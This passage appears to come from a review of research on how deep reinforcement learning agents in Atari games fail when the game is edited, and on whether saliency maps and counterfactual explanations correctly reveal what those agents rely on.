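Witty and colleagues trained their Amidar agents in a game that never varied. One could therefore object that deterministic training made the agents brittle, and that some randomness would fix the problem.

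Sticky actions, the random repeats that ruined the Brute's memorised games, would also ruin a route memorised by an agent. Each new action has a 25% chance of taking effect late. If a route needs ten changes of direction, the chance that all ten take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. For 50 changes, it is less than one in a million. The player soon drifts away from any memorised schedule, so the agent has to choose its moves based on the player's actual position.

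Blüml and colleagues report that they trained and tested all their agents with sticky actions, and began each test game with up to 30 idle steps. The agents earned their scores on the original games under these conditions, so they could already cope with this kind of disturbance, but most still did badly on the edited games. Agents can therefore be brittle even when their training isn't deterministic.

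Pong shows why sticky actions don't solve the problem. They change the timing of the agent's movements, which weakens accidental links between the clock and the player's position. But the opponent follows the ball in every game, however often an action sticks. Because their positions stay linked throughout training, the agent has no reason to prefer the ball as a cue. Breaking a link that comes from the game's rules requires changing the rules or the opponent.

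The objection is still partly valid for Amidar. None of the 32 variations prefills a segment, so an agent trained with sticky actions might handle that edit better. Random opening moves helped Witty and colleagues' agents. A direct test would train the same algorithm with and without sticky actions, then test both agents on the same edits.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they pick up the wrong visual cues, a cleaner description of the game might help. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues designed agents called SCoBots that use such a description. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size, then calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert that network into a decision tree that a person can read.

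A person can also remove relations before training. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, so the agent had to rely on relevant features such as the ball's position. They report that this corrected the problem. This result supports the shortcut explanation better than another edit to the game would, because the method changes what the agent can use without changing the game. However, the HackAtari paper notes that the same work added a penalty for keeping the paddle far from the ball, so removing the relation may not fully explain the correction.

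In the larger comparison by Blüml and colleagues, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variations that people also played. Other object-based agents used PPO with simplified images that mark objects with masks. Turning the Boxing player red cut ordinary PPO's score from 99 to −1, while an agent with binary masks scored 96 with and without the change. On Pong with the frozen opponent, an agent with object masks fell only from 18 to 12, while ordinary PPO fell from 18 to −15.

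These agents resist colour changes partly because their software finds objects by reading the game's memory, where a new colour can't hide them. A system that had to recognise the objects from the screen might still fail. The Pong result is more interesting because freezing the opponent changes how an object behaves. The masks still show the opponent's paddle, but the agent relied on it much less.

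Changes to the rules or the course of play still caused large losses in most cases. Every object-based agent scored zero when monkeys and coconuts were removed from Kangaroo. A clear description of the objects doesn't help an agent that has learned to earn its points by punching monkeys if there are no monkeys in the game.

Another approach is to give the agent both pixels and object-centred information. In their JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues cite the 2026 study *Do object channels improve robustness in deep reinforcement learning?* as an example. The mask results suggest that object-centred information can help with changes of appearance, but an agent that still receives the pixels could also keep using the old cues.

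### What the human comparison can settle

Blüml and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Participants received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for good scores. Of the 160 people who finished, 128 remained after exclusions, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 134. With 15 games, that is only about eight or nine people per game.

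People improved on 13 of the 15 variations, did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man.

One objection is that people bring knowledge the agents never had. They know that a red boxer is still a boxer and that a chicken can walk past a parked car. Some also had help from the instructions. A sample page for Freeway explains the goal and the scoring and mentions that all the cars have stopped.

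Blüml and colleagues use human scores to show that the variations are not harder, and for this purpose it doesn't matter where people's skill comes from. Prior knowledge matters more to the claim in their title, that agents are not close to human intelligence, because people and agents did not start from the same point. They accept that people have richer models of the world and argue that agents need similar built-in assumptions. This is a reasonable proposal for building better agents, but in making it they concede that the comparison measures more than how well people and agents learned the game.

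All participants played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement could come from learning the game. The researchers could have measured the effect of practice if half the participants had played the variation first, or if a separate group had played the original twice. Practice is unlikely to explain the jump from 1,373 to 7,540 in Frostbite, but it could easily explain the three-point improvement in Pong.

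Colour changes can also look different to people and agents. The agents receive small greyscale images, in which two colours that look very different to a person may have nearly the same brightness. An object could then almost disappear from the agent's input while remaining obvious to a human player. Control agents are most useful here. The Freeway agents trained with cars of a single colour scored 32.7, so the new cars were visible enough to learn from.

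### Variations that are not easier

People played worse in the altered Ms. Pac-Man maze, so by Blüml and colleagues' definition it isn't a simplification. They suggest that the participants were tired, since most scores had already fallen a little between practice and the first test. They also suggest that people may have learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people, too, partly memorised the game.

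After subtracting the score of random play, people lost about 37% on the new maze and the DQN lost about 90%, so the agent's larger loss still needs an explanation. In the earlier HackAtari experiment, PPO agents trained on a different maze scored almost the same as agents on the original. The three or more people tested did better on the different maze, but their scores varied so much that this is weak evidence. So a new maze is probably about as hard as the old one, and an agent that had learned to navigate should have kept more of its score.

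Bank Heist is a less convincing test because the edit makes the game harder even for a good player. It adds police cars that chase the player, and people's average score fell slightly, from 269 to 242. Every agent that played from ordinary images scored zero on the edited game.

An edit can also change how many points the game awards. In Asterix, the "obelix" variation raised the score of random play from 219 to 2,063. IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, and people's from 1,358 to 20,384, but these increases partly reflect larger rewards, so they don't show how much better anyone played. The performance change measure subtracts the random score but doesn't convert the remaining points to a common scale.

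Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their variations have no standard scale of difficulty. A 60% loss after a change of colour and a 60% loss after a change of maze are not equally serious, and averaging them hides the difference. Comparing several agents on the same variation avoids part of this problem. A researcher can also change one feature by increasing amounts, as with the one-pixel and three-pixel shifts of the Space Invaders shields.

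The JAXtari experiments test a wider mix of edits. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original versions of 15 games, with three runs of 10 million steps per game, then tested them on the available modifications. Scores fell on most modifications, including some that only replaced the pictures of objects or made the game easier. This matches the earlier pattern, and because the JAXtari games were written from scratch, editing the old console's memory can't explain it.

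The overall average is harder to interpret. The collection includes a larger paddle for Breakout, but also a very small one, a faster ball and a version of Beam Rider with a single life. Agents may score lower on the last three only because the games are harder. Delfosse and colleagues also report the size of each change without its direction and take the high values as evidence of consistent collapse. The values would be just as high if the agents had improved, so only the results that include direction support that conclusion.

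Two choices in the set-up limit what the JAXtari results add. Delfosse and colleagues switched off sticky actions, so their results can't help answer the objection about deterministic training. They also made PPO always take its most probable action. Keshari's briefly trained CoinRun agents did worse on new levels under that rule than when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, so part of the drop in performance in JAXtari could come from how the agents chose actions.

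Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to appearance, movement and rewards separately, and separating simplifications from harder variations. JAXtari is fast enough that training control agents for every modification would also be practical. A large drop in performance would then count as evidence of a shortcut only where those agents, or a simple hand-written player, could still do well.

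## Using altered states to check saliency maps

Before researchers can find an agent's shortcut by editing the game, they have to guess what the shortcut might be. In Pong, someone had to suspect that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. A saliency map seems to remove the need to guess, because it marks the parts of the screen that affect the network's output. Researchers have often used these maps to explain what Atari agents do, and altering the game state is one way to check those explanations.

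### How saliency maps are computed

Object masking is the simplest method. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, run a screen *s* through the network and note the Q-value of the chosen action *a*. They then paint over one object in the background colour, which gives the screen *s*ₒ, and run the network again. The object's saliency is the difference:

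$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent gives "go right" a Q-value of 12, and the value rises to 15 when a ghost is removed from the screen (both numbers are invented). The ghost's saliency is 12 − 15 = −3. Iyer and colleagues call such an object "bad" because the network predicts more reward without it.

Blur maps don't require a list of objects. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one patch at a time, centred on every fifth pixel of the latest frame only, and combined the resulting changes in the network's scores for all the actions. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the blur obscures the ball's exact position. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges that weren't in the picture.

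Gradient maps show how quickly the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. They take little computation, but Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found plain gradients too noisy to be much use for explaining agents that play Breakout and Seaquest.

All three methods intervene on pixels. Masking and blurring overwrite part of the image, while a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change without making it. The map therefore shows how the network responds to changed pixels, which may differ from how the agent would play if an enemy were removed from the game itself.

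An object can have a large saliency value without affecting the agent's choice. In the invented example, masking the ghost might raise every action's Q-value by 3, and the agent would still go right. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) shows that the difference between affecting Q-values and affecting the choice matters in practice. It compares five methods on DQNs in four games. Most of the methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good indicator of a state's value. SARFA, which isolates the effect on the chosen action, did not highlight the score in any map the researchers looked at.

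Huber and colleagues also replaced the weights of the network's output layer with random numbers. This layer has the most direct influence on the agent's decision, so a faithful map should change a lot. The blur map changed relatively little, but it became much more sensitive to those weights when they rewrote its formula to measure only the chosen action. In tests that hid pixels, maps made by covering patches in black did well when the test also used black, and poorly when it used random colours.

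### What researchers have claimed from the maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about agents that rested on saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 equated the salient areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For two of these, the evidence was Annasamy and Sycara's tests with the extra pellet and the upside-down formation. The third was about a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. In further games, suffocation was the agent's main cause of death.

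The sample is small, and 17 of the 46 claims come from one paper by Zhao Yang and colleagues. Without that paper, the share of claims with further evidence rises from 7% to about 10%, so most claims still have none.

Some of the claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood. A testable version would predict that the agent fires equally often at a diver and at an enemy in the same position.

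People also find the maps hard to read. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether a set of object maps came from the clip they had just watched. They were right 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed pattern: a concept is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They wrote three claims in this form after watching agents play:

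| Salient concept | Learned representation | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bricks in Breakout | Recognises a partly finished tunnel | Moves the paddle to send the ball there |
| Displayed score in Amidar | Uses the score as a guide to the board | Follows similar paths in each game |
| Enemy in Amidar | Recognises enemies close to the player | Avoids collisions |

The saliency map provides evidence for the first column and watching the agent provides evidence for the third, but the middle column is a guess about what connects them.

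### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested the three claims on A2C agents in Toybox. They edited the game state, then computed all three kinds of saliency map on the redrawn screens.

One experiment in Breakout started from a frame in which the tunnel was strongly salient. Shifting the wall of bricks sideways moves the tunnel but keeps its shape, so if the tunnel was salient because the network had recognised it, it should have stayed about equally salient. Instead, its saliency weakened when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the whole arrangement. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was no evidence that the agent could recognise a tunnel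 wherever it appeared.

The Amidar score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they fixed it at one value for the whole game;
- they started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

Under all four edits, the agent's reward diverged from normal, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency over the first 1,000 steps. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object masking and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps. For gradient maps, they were between 0.26 and 0.29 for three of the edits.

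The paper describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as insignificant, but its figures show p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. They are still weak, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Even that may overstate the relationship, because when an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues set its saliency to zero and held its reward at the last value for the remaining steps. Both measures then depart from their normal-game values together, which would produce some positive correlation by itself.

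This result shows that an agent's behaviour can change while saliency stays steady. The score did matter to the agent, because changing only the number on the screen changed how it played, so the result doesn't show that the map was wrong about the score. In a game that always runs the same way, the score rises along the agent's route and can serve as a clock. The effects of the edits fit that explanation, although an impossible score might also disrupt the network more generally.

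*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar case with stronger evidence. In Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents earned reward for moving right, saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the target reward on the training levels. When the experimenters blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These edits confirmed that the scoreboard, which the saliency maps had identified as something to test, was a shortcut.

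For the third claim, Atrey and colleagues recorded how far each Amidar enemy was from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies nearer or farther away and measured saliency again. If nearby enemies are more salient, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative:

| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, ordinary play | Blur, enemy moved |
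|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, because a correlation of −0.30 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below the 0.35 printed beside it. With that correction, object masking clearly shows the expected pattern for only one enemy.

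Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are not correlated, but this is too strong for the blur maps. In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were nearer, and the correlations were far too consistent to be chance, so the pattern people thought they saw was real. The correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something else in ordinary play, such as the stage of the game, was linked to both saliency and distance. Enemy 1 is a possible exception, with a weak effect in the expected direction (p = 0.01). It also had the largest sample, so a similar effect could have gone unnoticed for the others.

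The gradient maps provide little evidence here because every value printed for the moved enemies is zero, including the p-values. A regression that finds no effect would not give a p-value of zero, so these numbers look more like a failed measurement than a result.

### Whether saliency has to stay the same

The three studies assume that the relationship between what a trained network has learned and its saliency maps should still hold after the game is edited. Atrey and colleagues reason that it should because the network is fixed. This doesn't follow, because an object's saliency also depends on everything else on the screen.

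A hand-written Amidar player might turn away whenever an enemy is within three tiles. Masking an enemy changes this player's move only if that enemy is within three tiles and no other enemy is. Moving an enemy from ten tiles away to five therefore leaves its saliency at zero. If two enemies are within three tiles, both have a saliency of zero, since the player would turn away from either one alone. Distance and saliency could therefore be only weakly correlated over a whole game, even though the player was written to avoid enemies.

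A neural network's output changes more gradually than this, but the same problem applies. The enemy-distance study therefore cannot rule out that the agent avoids enemies, and it did not measure whether the agent turned away. Tosch and colleagues' test with the jump button disabled is better evidence of whether the agent avoids enemies because it recorded whether the agent survived.

The result from the mirrored Breakout screen is harder to dismiss. Breakout's rules are the same on both sides of the screen. If the agent's network gave matching outputs for every screen and its mirror image, including the blurred versions, the saliency map would be mirrored too. The map was not mirrored, so the network treats the two sides differently.

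Even this does not show how the agent behaves. A network could detect left and right tunnels separately, respond more strongly to one kind, and still send the ball to both. The one-brick test settled this question for two PPO agents by recording how quickly they hit the target.

The case studies thus undermine the evidence for these claims more than the claims themselves. If the saliency changes while the tunnel, ball and paddle stay in the same arrangement, the saliency in the original frame was not a good reason to believe that the agent recognises tunnels, although it may still recognise them.

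Low saliency can mislead as well. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the ball was barely salient while their Pong agent lined up its winning shot. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. But they blurred the ball only in the latest frame, and this agent's network had a memory of earlier frames. The network could have worked out the ball's position from that memory or from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. In that case, blurring the ball would have made little difference even if the agent was tracking it. A better test would be to move the ball in the game state and watch how the agent's paddle responds.

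Nobody has an independent record of what a trained network uses, so it is hard to say how often saliency maps mislead. Greydanus and colleagues got around this by adding pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, then training new agents to copy the expert. A control group was given random pixels there instead. The two groups appeared to play the same way, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested. Blur maps can therefore find a strong cue that is separate from the rest of the screen, which is easier than separating a ball from a paddle that moves with it.

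In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose testing explanation methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console so that a researcher can compute gradients through it, and checked that it reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games exactly. A researcher could use a saliency method to identify which byte of the console's memory controls a given pixel, then check the result against the correct answer. Their first demonstration traces the path from the joystick to the screen. A method that failed on the console would be hard to trust, though passing would not guarantee that it works on a trained network.

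### Saliency averaged over objects

Beylier and colleagues tried to make saliency maps more reliable by averaging across frames instead of inspecting them one at a time. They labelled the pixels of each object, added up the saliency within it, and averaged these sums over 50 screens. They call an object's share of the total the agent's attention to it. Their main saliency method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output into shares and passes them back through the layers to the pixels.

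They tracked agents from four algorithms during training on Breakout. Early on, all of the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. But DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible rewards, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

The same split appeared in the brick-colour test: QR-DQN, like DQN, failed almost completely, while A2C and PPO held up. To check whether any visual change would disrupt the DQNs, the researchers altered the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. None of the four algorithms did measurably worse.

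With only four algorithms, though, attention to bricks is hard to separate from the other differences between the DQN family and A2C and PPO. To limit these differences, a further experiment changed only the size of the store of past moves from which DQNs learn. Attention to the bricks reached about 60% with large stores but was closer to 25% with small ones. DQNs with smaller stores also coped better with recoloured bricks. The evidence is limited to three agents per size, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

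Smaller stores are not always better. In the icy maze that Suau and colleagues used, a DQN with a large store coped better with unfamiliar positions. A large store may help an agent adapt to changes in its position but make it depend more on how the game looks.

The percentages can be misleading because large objects tend to receive more saliency. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a custom version of Pong, attention to it was higher even before training. Comparing algorithms on the same screens avoids much of this bias, since the bricks are the same size for all of them. The DQNs' strong focus on bricks also appeared with gradient maps, blur maps and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image. But SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more weight for A2C and PPO, so the gap between algorithms depends partly on the saliency method.

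High attention to bricks also doesn't guarantee that a particular DQN will fail. The DQN that Blüml and colleagues tested kept its score when all the bricks turned red.

### When a map predicts the effect of an edit

The brick-colour test suits saliency maps because a map measures how strongly the network responds when pixels change, and recolouring the bricks changes pixels without affecting how the game works. The comparison also averaged over many screens and used the same ones for every agent. Under these conditions, higher saliency went with greater damage from the recolouring.

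Maps can also reveal faults that the score hides. Rosynski and colleagues had a network that earned more than 3,000 points, similar to a comparable working agent, but a gradient-based map showed a chaotic pattern in the branch that estimates the value of a state. They traced the pattern to two programming errors, one in how they linked the layers and one in how they merged the two branches.

Predictions from saliency maps are less reliable when an edit breaks a link between objects. Delfosse and colleagues note that the maps of their Pong agent suggested sensible reasons for its moves, yet the agent could not catch the ball once the opponent was invisible. A map that highlights both the ball and the opponent would fit a player that watches the ball and aims away from the opponent, but also one that uses the opponent to locate the ball. Hiding the opponent would affect these two players very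 differently.

A saliency map also cannot show whether a change in output is a mistake. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied saliency maps to networks that had learned to predict rewards in gridworlds and Atari games. The maps predicted how sensitive these networks were to changes in the game, but not whether the networks would still reward the right behaviour afterwards. Likewise, if removing an enemy in Amidar opens a safe route to several unfilled segments, a good player should take it, so a large change in the agent's output would be correct.

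## Counterfactual explanations of a single move

Someone watching an agent turn at a junction usually wants a reason for that turn, not an average over many games. In the Amidar project, Druce and colleagues wanted software that would explain, for example, that the agent went west to avoid the enemy and would have kept going in the same direction if the enemy had not been there. Their second example was that the agent went north to reach an unvisited patch and would have headed elsewhere if that patch had already been visited. They never got sensible explanations of this kind for their Amidar agent, but other researchers have used explanations of this form with other agents and games.

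### The general form

The tests described so far start with an edit and record the agent's response. A counterfactual explanation starts with a different action and looks for a small edit that would produce it. For a DQN in state *s* that chose action *a*, the aim is to find

$$s' = \arg\min_{x}\; d(s,x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_{b} Q(x,b) = a'$$

Here *x* is any candidate state, *d* measures how much *x* differs from the original state, and *a′* is the alternative action. If we only want to know why the agent didn't do something else, *a′* can be any action other than *a*.

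Suppose an Amidar agent is moving north, reaches a junction with an enemy ahead, and turns west. The invented Q-values below show how five versions of this state might affect its choice:

| Edit | West | North | South | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | West |
| Remove the enemy ahead | 8.4 | 9.1 | 6.1 | North |
| Move that enemy three tiles farther away | 8.3 | 8.6 | 6.0 | North |
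| Fill the next segment to the west | 7.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | North |
| Remove an enemy on the far side | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.1 | West |

Removing the enemy ahead raises the value of north by 1.6, enough to overtake west. Moving the enemy three tiles has the same effect, and is the smaller edit if *d* measures how far objects move. It also explains the choice more precisely, because it shows that the enemy's distance matters and not just its presence. Removing the distant enemy changes all three values but not the choice, so it doesn't explain this turn.

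A counterfactual explanation has to state the alternative action exactly. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) gives an example from the racing game Enduro, in which an agent moves left as a blue car approaches. The researchers describe this move as an attempt to avoid a collision, but when they removed the car, the agent still moved left and also accelerated. The edit therefore supports the claim that the car stopped the agent from accelerating, not that it made the agent go left.

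### Generating the altered screen

In a rewritten game, a program can try edits one by one. The original Atari games have no list of objects to edit, and a direct search over pixels works badly. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried an existing method of this kind and got pictures that were either unchanged or covered in specks. They instead trained neural networks to draw the altered screen, an idea that several of them had introduced in a 2019 workshop paper. The method explains agents trained with A3C, which give each action a probability, and it works as follows:

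1. The researchers split the agent's network in two. The first part turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, the agent's internal state. The second part turns that list into action probabilities.
2. The agent plays for 25 million steps, with 20% of its moves random, to provide training pictures.
3. A new network, the encoder, compresses each picture into 16 numbers. Another, the generator, redraws the picture from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
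4. The generator could ignore the probabilities if the 16 numbers already contained everything. A third network therefore tries to guess the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and training changes the encoder until those guesses fail. The generator then has to use the probabilities to draw whatever is related to the action.
5. A further pair of networks compresses the agent's internal state into 128 numbers. Their training arranges these points so that small movements between them still correspond to realistic internal states.
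6. To explain a move, the program starts at the point *w*₀ for the original screen and searches for a nearby point *w* that makes action *a′* likely.
7. The generator draws a new screen from the original 16 numbers and the action probabilities at *w*.

The search in step 6 minimises

$$\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D(w), a')\bigr)$$

where *D* turns *w* back into an internal state and π gives the probability of *a′* in that state. The first term keeps *w* close to the start, and the second falls as *a′* becomes more likely.

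In one Space Invaders example, an alien disappears and the action changes from moving left and shooting to moving right. Other pictures are less convincing, such as one from Seaquest in which the generator drew two submarines, although the player only ever has one.

Another limitation is that the search finds an internal state in which the agent would prefer *a′*, but the training does not require the agent to choose *a′* when it sees the finished picture.

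### What people learned from the pictures

Olson and colleagues first tested whether the pictures looked real. Thirty people who were not machine learning experts played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 pictures from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and pictures from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The gap of almost a full point between real and generated screens suggests the generated ones were less convincing. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two were equally convincing.

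In the second study, 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent had trained with its own ship hidden from view, but the two agents' scores were almost equal. Participants watched a video of each agent and guessed, then saw ten explained moves from each and guessed again. For the explanations, half saw generated pictures, and the other half saw the most similar real screen in which the agent had acted differently, with similarity measured by the agent's internal state.

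| Explanation (30 people each) | Correct before | Correct after | Named the exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Most similar real screen | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the exact fault after watching the videos. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the real screens clearly helped less. Even among 25 million stored frames, the best match sometimes differed greatly from the original, with many aliens added or removed.

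The task suited the generated pictures because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's pictures, so participants only had to notice which object stayed the same. Olson and colleagues also used a setting that produces larger changes for the faulty agent, which may have made its pictures look different for reasons unrelated to the fault.

The later study *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious doubt about these pictures. It applied the method to the same two agents and showed the agents the finished pictures. They chose the intended action only 18% and 17% of the time. Most of the pictures were therefore wrong about what would have changed a particular move, even though people could use them to find out what an agent ignored.

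### Training on the agent's actual choices

GANterfactual-RL addresses this problem by sorting screens into categories according to the agent's action, so that screens on which it goes left form one category and screens on which it goes right form another. A network then learns to translate pictures from one category to another, as image software can turn a horse into a zebra and leave the field unchanged. Training rewards the network for pictures that look real and that a second network assigns to the intended action. It also requires that translating a picture back restores the original.

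Three Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% to 28% with the older method. The two Space Invaders agents did so in 70% and 53% of cases. Part of the improvement came from removing duplicates from the training data and balancing the actions in it. Without these steps, the success rate for one Ms. Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

These are better results for agents with five or six possible actions, but about half of the Ms. Pac-Man explanations were still false. The test may have caused some of these failures, because the generator draws a single frame and Huber and colleagues copied it four times to fill the agent's input, which makes every object look stationary. *SAFE-RL* (2024), which presents a generator guided by saliency maps, criticises this shortcut and describes many pictures from both earlier methods as implausible or meaningless.

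Huber and colleagues also gave people a harder task than spotting a blind agent. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the normal score, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants saw five typical moves from each agent and had to pick out the object that mattered most to it. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals were right about an average of 0.8 of the three agents. The 28 who saw pictures from the older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw GANterfactual-RL pictures averaged 1.65.

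Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual. Nobody in the control group could fail that check, so the exclusions may have left the other two groups more attentive on average.

Better understanding didn't help participants choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer, and it didn't make them more satisfied with the explanations. The researchers tested only whether satisfaction was higher with GANterfactual-RL than with no counterfactuals, and the p-value of 0.996 suggests that it was lower. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures.

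### Comparing the outcomes of two actions

Another kind of explanation keeps the state and changes the action, to show what would have happened if, for example, the agent had gone north instead of west. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that plays both actions forward for a fixed number of steps and lists the outcomes that occur in only one of the two cases.

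A related method splits the reward into types and learns a separate Q-value for each, so that

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In a driving game, this might show that a turn loses two points of speed but gains five points of safety. It would reveal less about Amidar, where most of the reward comes from covering the board and losing a life brings no explicit penalty. Splitting the reward by time would be more useful there. It could show that going north brings three points quickly and then nothing, because an enemy ends the episode.

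*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines both ways of splitting the reward with a language model that users can question in ordinary English. A user can ask what would happen if the agent kept to another action for a while, behaved more cautiously, or followed a completely different rule. In the last case, the language model writes the new rule as code, and a simulator runs it. With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7% of questions to the right explanation tool. Kim and colleagues tested it on controlling the water levels in four connected tanks.

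*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for whole sequences of alternative actions that would have led to a better result, in tasks where actions are quantities rather than choices from a short list.

These comparisons can show that a move was good, but not why the network chose it. For example, an Amidar agent replaying a memorised route might turn west when going north would have led it into a fatal collision with an enemy, even if the enemy had no influence on its choice.

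### A separate causal model

An explanation also has to use terms that people understand. Druce and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the person if they had worn brighter clothing, but the system receives only pixels, with no separate input for clothing.

Some researchers have trained a separate causal model to predict the agent's actions from features that people can name, such as the number of enemies in an area. They can collect the training data by changing these features in the game and recording what the agent does. Software then queries the model to find which changes to the features would have led to a different action.

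The model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) links an agent's actions to later changes in the game and to the agent's reward, so it mainly explains what purpose a move served. In the paper's user study, 120 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and received explanations of the agents' behaviour.

More recently, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, built causal models from recordings of trained agents. They checked how well the models predicted the agents' actions in four simple environments and compared them with decision trees:

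| Environment | Causal model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| LunarLander | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| PongDuel | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 86.0% | 80.3% |

Accurate predictions do not show that the network uses the same features as the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their models as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not accounts of its internal computation. They also tested the explanations on eight experienced strategy-game players, who had to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS, a small strategy game. All eight answers were correct with the causal models, compared with four of eight without them. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory because the group was so small.

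Learning from recordings requires assuming that no important variable is missing. Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time as a feature, so that two things that tend to happen at the same stage of a game don't look like cause and effect. This would not work in a version of Amidar without randomness, where the enemies' positions always vary with time.

### Finding planted failures in StarCraft II

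Druce and colleagues built failures into an agent, so they could check their explanations against a known cause. In their StarCraft II task, two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of three enemies. Participants could control both groups or hand one to the agent, and they earned points for surviving marines and for the condition of the base's supply depot.

The agent performed badly in about a third of the waves. One planted rule made it stop attacking and walk towards the enemies whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

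Participants, who had typically played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, first did the task alone, then with the agent, and finally with the agent after studying explanations of its moves. Their understanding and scores improved after the explanations, but Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement before then. Participants became better at deciding when to use the agent, and many used their own marines to lure enemies away from places where the agent would fail.

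This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating, because people used what they had learned to avoid real failures. But the explanations came last, so practice may have contributed, and participants read them aloud and discussed them in a guided tutorial. The failures also depended on the position, health and number of units, which are easy to express in readable features. A fault that depended on an odd pattern of pixels would have been much harder to explain.

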